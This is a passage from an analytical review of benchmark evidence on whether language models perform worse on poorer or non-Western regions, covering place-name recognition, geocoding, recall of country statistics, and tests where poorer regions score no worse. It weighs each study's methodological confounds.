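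*From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding all model output from the annotators. It tested ten language models on documents from a United Nations disaster archive. Of the 708 locations in the answer key, GPT-5.4 found 84%, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 each found 82%, and a combination of spaCy and a gazetteer found 43%. The advantage of language models over older software therefore does not depend on an answer key that favours them. These three models missed 16 to 18% of the locations, much more than the 1% given earlier for GPT-5, mostly, it seems, because the task was harder. They had to report only places that a disaster had directly affected, so they needed to understand the event as well as spot the name. The results combine all countries, so they cannot show whether the extra misses were spread evenly among them.

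### Geocoding: a smaller income gap in the opposite direction

The claim that strong models close the gap holds up less well on geocoding. The agent made fewer errors than the rule-based program in every group of countries, but the improvement varied widely between groups. The error rates in the table use the 161 km rule.

| Places in | Errors, rule-based program | Errors, agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
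| Asia | 43% | 24% | 44% |
| Africa | 34% | 25% | 26% |
| Americas | 44% | 6% | 86% |
| Europe | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Low-income countries | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 44% | 21% | 52% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 42% | 23% | 45% |
| High-income countries | 65% | 7% | 89% |

The gap between continents did not shrink. It was 24 points with the rule-based program and 25 points with the agent, but the ranking reversed. Africa went from the lowest error rate to the highest, and Europe went from the highest to the lowest.

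The gap in error rates between income groups fell from 35 percentage points to 18, which Cafferata and colleagues describe as more uniform performance, but the order of the groups reversed. The old program had its highest error rate on high-income countries (65%) and its lowest on low-income ones (30%). The agent had its highest on low-income countries (25%) and its lowest on high-income ones (7%). The error rate for low-income countries was less than half that of high-income countries with the old program, and about three and a half times as high with the agent. Errors fell by 89% for high-income countries, and the same reduction would have left low-income countries with an error rate of only about 3%.

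The agent replaced a gap that had favoured poor countries with a smaller one that favoured rich countries. Errors fell by 5 points in low-income countries, less than in any other group.

Some of these figures could be due to chance. If the 47 documents resemble the full set, fewer than 20 of the 969 names were in Europe, and a program with a true error rate of 10% could easily get all of them right. Cafferata and colleagues do not give the number of names in each income group, but if 400 were in low-income countries, the 5-point improvement there would be close to what chance alone can produce. The agent's 18-point gap between low- and high-income countries is harder to attribute to chance. Even with only 50 high-income names, it would be about four times the standard error, though any such estimate understates the uncertainty because names from the same document tend to be right or wrong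 together.

The old program's error rates seem inconsistent. It placed 71% of all names within 161 km of the right location, an overall error rate of 29%, yet its error rate was at least 30% in every income group and at least 34% on every continent. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so either many names fell outside every group or, more probably, each region's error rate also counts names that the program wrongly placed there.

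If the second explanation is right, high-income countries score badly for the same reason Europe scored badly on false marks. Suppose the documents name 20 places in rich countries and 400 in poor ones. A program places all 20 rich-country names correctly but also puts 30 poor-country names in rich countries. Its error rate for rich countries is 30 out of 50, or 60%, while the same 30 mistakes add only about 7 points to the rate for poor countries. This would fit the earlier test by Belliardo and colleagues, in which the same rules found every Western place but also assigned too many places to the West. The fall from 65% to 7% would then mainly mean that the agent stopped wrongly placing points in rich countries.

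Shared place names may also explain the old program's errors in the Americas. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, calculated that 40% of locations in the United States share their name with another location, and that such duplicates are relatively rare in North Africa and the Middle East. An agent that reads the surrounding text should gain most where names are ambiguous. But the figure for the United Kingdom was only about 10%, so ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the errors in Europe.

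### Why recognition and geocoding came apart

The argument about reading predicts a difference of this kind. A model can recognise a name from the text alone, but to put it on a map, the model also needs coordinates. The text rarely gives those, so they usually have to come from the model's memory or a gazetteer.

The geographic knowledge a model learns in training is a poor substitute for a gazetteer. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) tested five text encoders, models that turn passages into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. When one encoder searched for descriptions of places in Australia, it ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, above every major Australian city. Guiding the search with a gazetteer's hierarchy of continents, countries and provinces reduced the large errors but did little to help find the exact place.

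Cafferata and colleagues acknowledge that their agent inherits the biases of GeoNames, the database it searches. Like the older geoparsers, the agent cannot select a village that GeoNames lacks, however carefully it reads the report. The answer key also consists of GeoNames entries, so it has no correct answer for a missing village. Thin coverage is therefore a plausible reason for the remaining errors in low-income countries, but the team did not count how many it caused.

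Other errors involved vague references to large areas. For "eastern South Sudan", the agent chose Eastern Equatoria, a state in the south-east of the country, while the answer key listed South Sudan as a whole. Their centres are several hundred kilometres apart, so this counts as an error under the 161 km rule, although the agent's choice is arguably no worse a description. For "Dar-fur", it chose North Darfur instead of the wider region. Such references may be more common in reports on some countries than on others, and they would raise the measured error for those countries even with a perfect gazetteer.

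### Other tests of models on place names

Earlier models did not show near-equal recognition. In experiments with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the GDELT Project reported "extreme Western bias". The model extracted well-known names but missed local ones that rarely appear on the Western web, and it returned a different list each time. In a related GDELT experiment on Indian place names, GPT-4 did badly, and Google's Gemini Pro did much better but still poorly. Both did far worse than older dedicated software. If those results are typical of their time, the improvement by GPT-5 in 2025 was large.

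Results from a newer Google model are consistent with the view that the gap closes. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) tested how well software could identify the country a text referred to. One test set contained about 57,000 image captions, each with its original location replaced by the name of a different town or city from GeoNames. Another contained 1,665 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned cities in ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan. The table shows recall.

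| Method | Places worldwide | Ten low-GDP countries |
|---|---|---|
| Name-recognition program with database lookup | 41% | 21% |
| Geoparsepy, an older geoparser | 49% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 91% |

None of the three language models did worse on the ten countries, while the name-recognition program's recall fell by half. But the models' higher scores don't show that they favour those countries, because the texts differ. A Wikipedia sentence about a city in Botswana is likely to contain useful clues, whereas a caption with a swapped name contains few clues or even misleading ones. Basu and colleagues also chose the ten countries for low GDP, which partly reflects small populations, and the group includes Malta and Uruguay, which the World Bank classes as high-income.

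Small open-weight models also outperform older tools on text about a poorer country. In *Multilingual Synthetic Corpora for Geoparsing Using Large Language Models*, Ilyankou, Welscher and colleagues used language models to write short texts about places in Austria, Belarus, Finland and Ghana, then tested other programs on them. Language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters beat the spaCy and RoBERTa tools in all four countries. The best single set-up had an F1 score of 84% over all four languages, compared with 48% for the best older tool. Scores did not follow national income, as the best result was higher for Belarus (92%) than for Austria (84%).

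The evidence on Ghana is thin, though, with only 43 texts and 101 place mentions. The researchers could use only places that had both an entry in OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and a linked Wikipedia article, so they sampled 50 places in Ghana, compared with 200 each in Austria and Finland. The test therefore left out the undocumented villages where software is most likely to fail. Qwen3-14B wrote the Ghanaian texts and also scored best on them.

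In *Should We Ask an LLM?*, by contrast, Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026) found large differences between countries. They gave nine open-weight models, with 3 to 42 billion parameters, local news articles with one place name marked, and asked for its country, state or province, and county or district. The best model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), had an F1 score of 99% for countries. But averaged over the nine models, the country was missing from 58% of answers for places in Iran, 56% for Iraq, 49% for Egypt and 45% for Pakistan, compared with 25% for France and 9% for Cyprus.

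A "miss" here means that the model left the country field blank, which may not reflect a lack of knowledge. American local news tends to mention Iran or Iraq as whole countries, and a model that has already written "Iran" as the place name may not repeat it in the country field. The results for states and provinces partly fit this explanation, since models also left that field blank for 30% of mentions of Alabama and 21% of mentions of Iowa. But they did so for 82% of mentions of Gaza, and this habit alone would not explain the difference. About three quarters of the names in the test were in North America, and most other countries had only a few dozen mentions, so the percentages are rough. The models were also much weaker than GPT-5, so their failures do not contradict a claim about the strongest models.

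Two larger projects show how well language models work with place databases but provide little evidence about regional differences. In *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models*, Ronco, Delforge and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to tidy the location descriptions in a global disaster database, giving it the country in the prompt, and then looked up the places in three databases. They located 14,215 disasters, 92% of those with any location information. They state that performance was consistent across world regions, with no evident bias towards high-income areas, but they don't report accuracy by region. Andreozzi and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 10,000 documents and found a map entry for 81% of the locations it extracted. In a random check of 75 of those entries, 74 were the right place. The check did not cover the 19% of locations without an entry, and poorly mapped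 countries could account for a large share of these.

A weak model can perform worse on some regions than others even when it is given text containing the answers. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested XLM-V, a small multilingual model from 2023, on questions about passages that contained the answers. In Arabic, its F1 score was 89% when the answer was a Western location and 65% when it was an Arab one. In English, the scores were 98% and 92%. The humanitarian documents in the GPT-5 test were all in English.

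## The case that the gap persists: facts about countries

The argument that the regional gap persists rests mainly on questions that models must answer from memory, such as "What percentage of people in Chad have electricity?" Stronger models answer more of these questions correctly. But in a 2026 test that asked matching questions about Britain, the United States and Nigeria, the strongest models outperformed the weaker ones by much less on Nigeria than on the other two countries.

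### World Bank statistics and the models of 2023

Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models, ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-4 and Gemini, 2,225 questions each about 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment, maternal deaths, carbon dioxide emissions per person and access to electricity. They measured the error in each answer as |a − b| ÷ max(a, b), where a is the model's number and b is the World Bank's average for the three most recent years. An error of 0.5 means that one number is twice the other.

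The mean error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose as income fell, from 0.346 in high-income countries to 0.480 in low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income.

These means probably understate the difference for a typical question. The World Bank's North America consists of the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and the models did unusually badly on Bermuda. In a version of the analysis without GPT-4, the median error was twice as high for low-income countries (0.50) as for high-income ones (0.25), while the mean error was 1.4 times as high.

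High-income countries had the smallest error in 19 of the 20 models, and low-income countries had the largest in 18. To see how large a gap chance would produce, Moayeri and colleagues shuffled the countries into random groups ten times. For nearly every model, the real gap was far larger than the gap between random groups.

The most accurate model of 2023 had not narrowed the gap between regions in relative terms, though it may have done so in absolute terms. Its mean error was 0.19, while most models had a mean error near 0.4. But every model's error was at least 0.1 higher in its worst region than in its best. The best region's error cannot be higher than the model's overall average, so for the most accurate model it was at most 0.19. The error in that model's worst region was therefore at least 1.5 times the error in its best. The ratio for all 20 models together was also about 1.5. Between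 income groups, four models had gaps below 0.1, and one of those four could search the web.

### Easy guesses and unreliable statistics

Some answers about rich countries are easy to guess. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a program that always answered "100%" would have no error for most of those countries. For a country where 12% of people have electricity, the same answer would have an error of 0.88, and a guess of 50% would have an error of 0.76. The models' errors on this statistic did tend to be larger where fewer people had access, with a correlation of −0.35.

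Electricity cannot explain the whole income gap, though. It is one of 11 statistics, so it would need a gap of about 1.5 to produce the average gap of 0.134 by itself, and the error cannot exceed 1. Carbon dioxide emissions, renewable energy and unemployment seem to have contributed most.

Guessing may still have contributed to those results. If unemployment were between 3% and 8% in most rich countries but anywhere from 1% to 30% in poor ones, a guess of 5% would usually be closer for a rich country. A good control would be a program that always gives the typical value for a country's income group. Shuffling the countries into random groups does not control for this effect. The results therefore show that the models' answers were less reliable for poorer countries, which is what matters to someone relying on them, but not how much of the difference came from missing knowledge.

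Another objection is that the reference figures may be less accurate for poor countries. A government that rarely takes a census has to estimate its population between censuses, and the next census can change the estimate a lot, as it recently did in Togo. A model that had correctly learned Togo's old figure would now have an error of 0.117 on that question, nearly as large as the average gap between income groups.

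Moayeri and colleagues made two checks that partly answer this. World Bank figures for single years differed from the three-year averages by only 5.6% on average. The gap between low- and high-income countries was 0.133 when the question named the year 2021 and 0.141 when it named no year, so confusion about the year explains little of the gap. Neither check covers later revisions to a given year's figure or shows whether figures change more for poor countries than for rich ones.

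Leaving out missing answers could bias the result in the other direction. The researchers excluded the roughly 11% of responses from which the software could not extract a number, usually because the model had not given one. If models declined to answer more often about poor countries, the measured gap was too small.

### News events

Statistics are hard to recall, and a model might do better on events that many newspapers covered. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about notable events in 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025. They collected the news articles cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of events for each country. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote questions and answers from the articles and graded the responses. It agreed with a human grader on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

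The nine models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, two versions of Qwen and two Brazilian models, Sabiá-3 and Sabiazinho-3. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the countries than for the United States, and up to 41 points lower for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some models' training data ended in 2023, so Almeida and colleagues separately scored the events from before that year. On those events, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40 points.

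GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy but still had substantial regional gaps. It beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the full set of events but by only 2 points on those before 2023, so most of its advantage came from having seen more recent news. The small gain on older events makes it unlikely that accuracy on the lower-scoring countries generally caught up, although an overall average could hide gains in countries with few questions.

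Almeida and colleagues report that accuracy on the events before 2023 had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP, and they suggest that models remember more about wealthier countries. But they used total GDP, which measures the size of an economy. In their data for 2015, Nigeria's economy was more than twice as large as Portugal's, although the average person in Portugal was much richer. The correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income per person with education and life expectancy, was lower, at 0.55. Accuracy may therefore depend more on the size of a country's economy than on how rich its people are. But the comparison covers only 22 countries, so the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

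A more serious problem is that the countries did not get the same questions. Britain had 4,242 questions in English, and Papua New Guinea had 59. In a list of the year's events, an American entry may be a presidential election covered worldwide, while a smaller country's entry may be an event few people outside it noticed. A lower score could therefore reflect harder questions as well as weaker knowledge of the country. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found the same problem with French-language trivia, where scores by continent reflected the topics and difficulty of the questions as well as what the models knew about each continent.

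### The same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this problem by asking about the same things in each country. Native speakers of Nigerian languages and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health. A question might ask for a country's fertility rate in a given year. The researchers asked the models each question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, using a local equivalent where simply changing the country's name would have sounded unnatural. The correct answers came from each country's official statistics.

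The questions also exist in four Nigerian languages, but these results are for English, so they do not depend on how well a model reads Yorùbá or Hausa. Average accuracy across eight models was 20.1% for Nigeria, 49.2% for Britain and 50.2% for the United States.

The three strongest models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The other five were Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters), Mistral Large 3, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1. The last two have 8 billion parameters each, and their developers had trained them further on African languages. For the five weaker models, the table shows British and American scores as a range calculated from the overall averages.

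| Models | Nigeria | Britain and the United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest | 28–29% | 66–79% | 37–51 points |
| Other five, average | 15% | 31–41% | 16–26 points |

The strongest models got nearly twice as many of the Nigerian questions right as the others did, but their gap between Nigeria and the other two countries was larger because they had improved far more on Britain and the United States. They were also wrong at least twice as often about Nigeria as about the other two countries, while the weaker models were wrong at most 1.4 times as often. Only the ratio of correct answers was about the same for both groups, which were right between 2 and 3 times as often about Britain and the United States as about Nigeria.

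This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the gap closes as models improve. But it compares models of different strengths at one time rather than following one company's models through several versions. Its three strongest models were no longer the best available by the end of 2026.

Guessing matters less here than it did with the World Bank questions, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the official figure or comes very close. Guessing could still help with questions about water and sanitation, since almost everyone in Britain and the United States has both. Eight of the British answers and nine of the American ones come from an international programme that monitors water and sanitation. If the models got all of these right by guessing, and all the matching Nigerian questions wrong, removing them would only reduce the average gap from about 30 points to 23.

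The age of the statistics is harder to rule out as an explanation. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, whose final report appeared in 2025. The models may have had little time to learn these figures before their training ended. The American and British answers come from a wider range of releases, many several years older and so more likely to appear in news reports and reference works.

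Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models were about as accurate on the 2006 Nigerian census (9.2%) as on the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions concern the census, too few to show that the age of the data makes no difference.

Because the 100 questions rely on one survey, they are also not independent tests of what a model knows about Nigeria. A model that had thoroughly learned the survey report could answer most of them. The result is strong evidence that current models lack the figures in that report, but weaker evidence about their knowledge of Nigerian statistics in general.

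### Claude Opus 5 on 54 African countries

To find out whether Nigeria was typical, Afolabi and colleagues wrote between 118 and 125 English questions about each of Africa's 54 countries and put them to Claude Opus 5. Most were questions about statistics, whose answers came from the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys in developing countries. The rest covered culture and politics.

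| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

Any regional gap for Opus 5 can only be small on questions about culture and politics, such as those on capitals, leaders and landmarks. Even if Opus 5 answered every such question about Europe correctly, its score for Africa would be only about 2 to 4 points lower. Afolabi and colleagues did not ask these questions about countries outside Africa, so the actual difference is unknown. A gap might also reappear on harder cultural questions.

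With all three subjects combined, accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. These figures overstate the models' accuracy on statistics, because every country's score includes about 25 easy questions. If Opus 5 did about as well on each country's easy questions as it did on easy questions overall, its accuracy on statistics alone was roughly 11% for Chad and 49% for Morocco.

Some of the variation is due to chance. If the model's true accuracy were the same for every country, the highest and lowest of the 54 scores would typically be about 16 points apart. The actual spread was 30 points, so some countries really were harder for the model than others.

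Within Africa, the model showed no tendency to score lower on poorer countries, even though it scored much lower on African statistics than on British or American ones. The Seychelles, a high-income country, had the second-lowest score, at 29.4%. Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, scored 45.6%, well ahead of the much richer Botswana at 33.6%. Low-income countries averaged just under 40%, as did upper-middle- and high-income countries taken together.

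### Are numbers hard everywhere?

Language models have trouble with exact numbers in general, so a low score on African statistics could be due mostly to the numbers rather than the region. Afolabi and colleagues point out that *LocalBench* (2025) found a similar contrast for US counties, where models answered 56.8% of narrative questions correctly but fewer than 15.5% of numerical ones.

The matched questions help to separate the effect of place from a general weakness with numbers. They cover the same statistics in all three countries, so that weakness should lower the score for each. The strongest models, including Opus 5, got 66% to 79% right for Britain and the United States. Nobody has tested Opus 5 here on British and American culture and politics, but if it would get nearly everything right, then switching to statistics lowers its score by 20 to 35 points in those countries. Its 26%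 on African statistics is another 40 to 53 points lower. On these rough figures, the difference between places is larger than the general difficulty with numbers.

The second part of this estimate is less secure than the first because the models answered different, possibly harder, questions about the 54 countries than about Britain and the United States. The comparison is sound only for Nigeria, since Opus 5's score for Nigeria on the matched set is 28% in English, close to its average for the continent.

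Conflicting sources may lower the African scores further. For example, the World Bank and the national household surveys give different fertility rates for some countries. Afolabi and colleagues used one source per statistic for every country, which makes the African countries comparable with one another. But a model could lose the point for correctly recalling the other source's official figure, although the graders' notes listed some acceptable alternatives. It is unknown how many wrong answers were of this kind, but such conflicts would have to be extremely common to explain a score as low as 26%.

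Opus 5 also graded the answers, including its own. A model might be lenient with itself, but that would raise its scores for every country, not create a gap between them. GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 had almost the same results on Nigeria, which also suggests that any leniency was small.

### Other results from the models of 2026

*ListQA*, published in October 2026, offers weaker evidence that the gap persists. It found that models of every size and from every developer performed worse on African and Asian material. Its 9,045 questions ask for lists, such as all the stadiums of a certain size that opened in California in a given period. Among models answering without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 35.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, scored 60.7%.

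As in the test on news events, the questions differ between regions, and the annotators chose the Wikipedia tables behind them. North America accounts for 78% of the questions. Europe and Asia account for about 70% of the rest, which leaves only about 600 for Africa, South America and Oceania combined. The high scores for South America may likewise be partly due to which tables the annotators happened to pick.

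A gap also appears in what models know about people's customs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' predictions with the answers of people in 90 societies. In the table, the correlation shows how well a model predicted which behaviours people in a society would rate higher than others, and the mean error shows how far its ratings were from theirs.

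| Model and measure | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, correlation | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4, correlation | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5, mean error | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4, mean error | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mean error | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The correlation for Africa was 0.11 lower than for the West with GPT-5 and 0.10 lower with GPT-5.4. The gap in mean error nearly disappeared with GPT-5.4, but mostly because its predictions for the West were worse than GPT-5's. The two models ran with different reasoning settings, so the change may not be due to the newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest errors in every region, but it still did worse on Africa than on any other region.

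*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) also found lower accuracy for low-income regions. It tested Gemini 3 Flash, two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma 3 on questions about distances, directions and boundaries in 201 countries and territories. These questions depend heavily on calculation, and Gemini 3 Flash answered only 23% of them correctly from memory. The regional gap grew when the researchers gave the models the facts they needed, so missing knowledge cannot be its only cause.

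Scores can appear much more uniform across countries when a test measures something other than recall. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a DeepSeek model about public services in 166 countries, such as how to renew an identity card. Answer quality varied fairly little between countries, with a standard deviation of 0.79 on a ten-point scale. But the models could search the web, and the graders scored how specific and detailed the answers were and whether they pointed to official sources, without checking whether the answers were true.

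Models' gaps in local knowledge are not always largest for poor countries. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), models did no better than chance on 38% of questions about Qatar and 37% of those about Israel, compared with 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria.

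## Tests in which poorer or non-Western regions do no worse

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written for governments, models recall facts about lower-income countries less well. But some researchers have found no such pattern on the tasks they tested, or have found the reverse. Their results suggest that performance varies by place, but which places do worst depends on the task.

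One reason is that the same question can be harder in one country than in another, regardless of what a model has learned about each. Working out the local time is harder where clocks change twice a year, and the number of AI laws is easy to guess where there are none. A result that favours poorer countries may mean that models have learned a lot about them, or only that their questions were easier. The old rule-based geocoder's high error in Europe was probably misleading too, because it seems to have included places outside Europe that were wrongly located there.

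The tests in this section are good evidence that poorer countries do not get worse results on every task, but they do little to show that models know as much about poorer countries as about rich ones.

### The time in another city

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, asked eight open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 about the time in 289 cities, covering 217 countries and territories. Each question gave the date and time in one city, such as Zagreb, and asked for the time in another, such as Lagos, either at that moment or some hours later. The best model, Llama3-70B, correctly answered 56% of the questions about the same moment and 33% of those about a later time.

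Llama3-70B did best on questions asking for the time in an African country. It also did well on South America and the area around Russia, and significantly worse on North America, Oceania, Greenland and Antarctica. The results showed no clear advantage for richer or more populous countries.

When the researchers asked only for each city's time zone, Llama3-70B was right for 90% of the cities, but it often failed to use this information in a longer calculation. Most of the errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge. When the researchers included the time zones in the prompt, the model's accuracy on the harder questions rose from 33% to 76%.

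Clock changes probably explain part of the regional pattern. Most African countries keep the same time all year, while most of the United States and Canada moves the clock forward for about two thirds of the year. A model that always uses winter time will be an hour off on those dates, unless the clocks in the other city have moved too. In one example, Llama3-70B had to convert an October time in Vaduz, Liechtenstein, to the time in Libreville, Gabon. It treated the two cities as having the same time, which is true only in winter, so its answer was an hour late.

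Holtermann and colleagues examined 200 of the model's wrong answers to the harder questions and attributed 25% to clock changes. The model got about two thirds of these questions wrong, so clock changes accounted for errors in roughly one in six answers. Those errors can occur only when at least one of the two cities changes its clocks, so they could lower some regions' scores considerably. But they cannot fully explain the regional differences, because nearly all of Europe changes its clocks and Europe was not among the weakest regions.

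The number of time zones in a country is a less convincing explanation, because Russia has 11 and the model did well there. Russia also stopped changing its clocks years ago, which fits the clock-change explanation better. The researchers did not test either explanation by comparing countries with and without clock changes, or with few and many time zones.

The choice of cities may matter as much. The cities came from a database of the world's time zones, which usually lists an African country under its capital or largest city. For North America it also lists small places with unusual clock histories, such as Atikokan in Canada and Atka in Alaska. The comparison was therefore partly between African capitals and remote North American towns. Familiarity with the names affected accuracy. Llama3-70B was right 54% of the time when both city names were fairly predictable to the model in a short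 sentence, and 30% of the time when both were in the least predictable quarter.

The test is therefore evidence against a gap between rich and poor regions on this task, at least for models of that period. It does not contradict the gap in factual recall, because the questions differed in difficulty and the sample favoured well-known African cities.

### Statistics about AI policy

*Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) found a similar reversal with newer models. Hung asked four open-weight models for figures such as a country's number of AI publications, patents or laws in a given year. The questions covered 18 statistics and about 2,990 combinations of country, statistic and year, and Hung worded each question three ways. The table shows the percentage of answers within 10% of the true figure.

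| Model | "Global North" | "Global South" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 25 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11 | 16 |

Accuracy was highest for Africa, at 35%, compared with 24% for Europe. Hung reports that the odds of "confident fabrication" were about half as high for Africa as for Europe (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.71).

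Hung's software labeled any number more than 10% from the true value a "fabrication", whether or not the model had made it up. If the true value is 100, answers of 88 and 5,000 both count as fabrications. The software had separate categories for declining to answer, describing the figure only in words, and answering about the wrong country, year or statistic, but together these made up about 1% of responses. The odds ratio therefore compares wrong answers, and differences in how often models declined cannot explain it.

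An odds ratio of 0.52 also does not mean half as many errors. If 75% of answers about Europe are wrong, the odds of an error are 3 to 1. Multiplying by 0.52 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, so 61% of answers about Africa are wrong.

Hung offers two explanations for the reversal. The first is that the 10% rule favours countries with small numbers, since an answer of 40 passes when the true value is 44, while 12,000 fails when the true value is 15,000. This example does not show a bias in the rule, because the second answer is proportionally further from the truth. The rule is strict for very small counts, since only an answer of 4 passes when the true value is 4. But small values can still be easier to guess. If a country passed no AI laws in 2023, a model can answer zero correctly without any information about that country's laws. The question about laws accounts for only about 4% of the combinations,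 so easy zeros would have to be common in other statistics too to explain the whole difference.

The second explanation is that the models were not asked the same questions about every country. Hung points to questions about the computing power and size of AI models, figures that exist almost only for a few rich countries. The four models tested got these right 1.8% of the time. But such questions made up less than 4% of the total, and leaving them out would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

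Other statistics had the same problem on a larger scale. Ten of the 18 covered no more than 36 countries. The two on security breaches at companies, for example, covered mainly European countries and almost none in the Global South. Hung's analysis adjusted for the theme of each question but not for the individual statistic. One theme combined a World Bank index covering 198 countries with a survey of businesses in 34, so adjusting for theme could not ensure that regions were compared on the same statistics.

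*NaijaFacts* also tested Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-235B. They were in its group of weaker models, which on average did much worse on Nigeria than on Britain and the United States on matched questions. Since the two tests included some of the same models, the gap probably reversed more because of the questions than because of the models. Hung's result is a reason not to assume that an AI-generated figure about Europe is more reliable than one about Africa, but it is weak evidence that models have learned more about Africa.

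### Descriptions of rituals

Reading a text about a place requires different skills from recalling facts about it. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, gave models anthropologists' descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures and asked whether each ritual had features such as dancing or singing. The models did poorly overall, with a best average F1 score of 0.41 on the main set of 115 features.

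Six of the seven models received the texts themselves. Four of these (GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3.1 and a small version of Qwen 3) scored significantly lower on North American texts than on those from at least one other region. Three of the four did significantly better on African texts than on North American ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on texts from Oceania than on those from Africa or Europe, and Llama 3.2 showed no significant regional differences.

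After allowing for factors such as text length and reading difficulty, Goodall and colleagues found a small North American disadvantage of 0.03 to 0.04 on the F1 scale. It was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis, and only 47 of the 535 texts in the regional comparison were North American. Anthropologists working in North America have also written mostly about Indigenous peoples, so the result is probably weak evidence of how models handle the mainstream culture of a rich country. In the earlier tests of name-recognition software, Indigenous news from Canada and Oceania also had the lowest scores.

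The seventh model, Perplexity Sonar, received only the name of the ritual and culture and the author, date and title of the source, and had to search the web for the rest. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from six other regions, including Africa, Asia and North America. The answer key was the same as for the other models, but a European advantage appeared when the model had to find the information itself. This comparison involves one fairly weak model and 23 European texts, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that supplying the text removes much of a rich region's advantage. The results for the six models that read the texts are modest evidence against a Western advantage in reading, and their low scores on North America most likely reflect the sample.

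### Missing sections of GPS routes

A test of map reading seems to support the opposite conclusion. Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, removed a section from recordings of real journeys and gave seven models a description of the nearby roads. The models had to choose a path across the gap and then write out its coordinates. The score combines the share of the true route that lay within 10 metres of the model's path with the share of the model's path that lay within 10 metres of the true route.

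The full results cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that models did consistently worse on the Global South than on the Global North, with differences of up to 50%.

| Region | Test journeys | Main locations | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 53 | San Francisco | 67 | 66 | 65 |
| Southeast Asia | 203 | Kuala Lumpur | 67 | 65 | 60 |
| Europe | 148 | Vienna, Istanbul | 65 | 58 | 56 |
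| East Asia | 41 | Hong Kong | 62 | 54 | 52 |
| Oceania | 69 | Sydney, Melbourne | 53 | 44 | 46 |
| Central Asia | 17 | Uzbekistan | 50 | 43 | 47 |
| Middle East | 30 | Persepolis, Iran | 36 | 41 | 28 |
| South America | 3 | Rio de Janeiro | 47 | 41 | 31 |
| South Asia | 3 | Bhutan | 81 | 26 | 30 |
| Africa | 2 | Kenya, Tanzania | 33 | 23 | 11 |

The largest gaps, such as DeepSeek-V3's 54 points between North America and Africa, depend on two African journeys. Scores from such small samples are unstable. For South Asia, GPT-4.1 scored 81 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 26 on the same three journeys in Bhutan.

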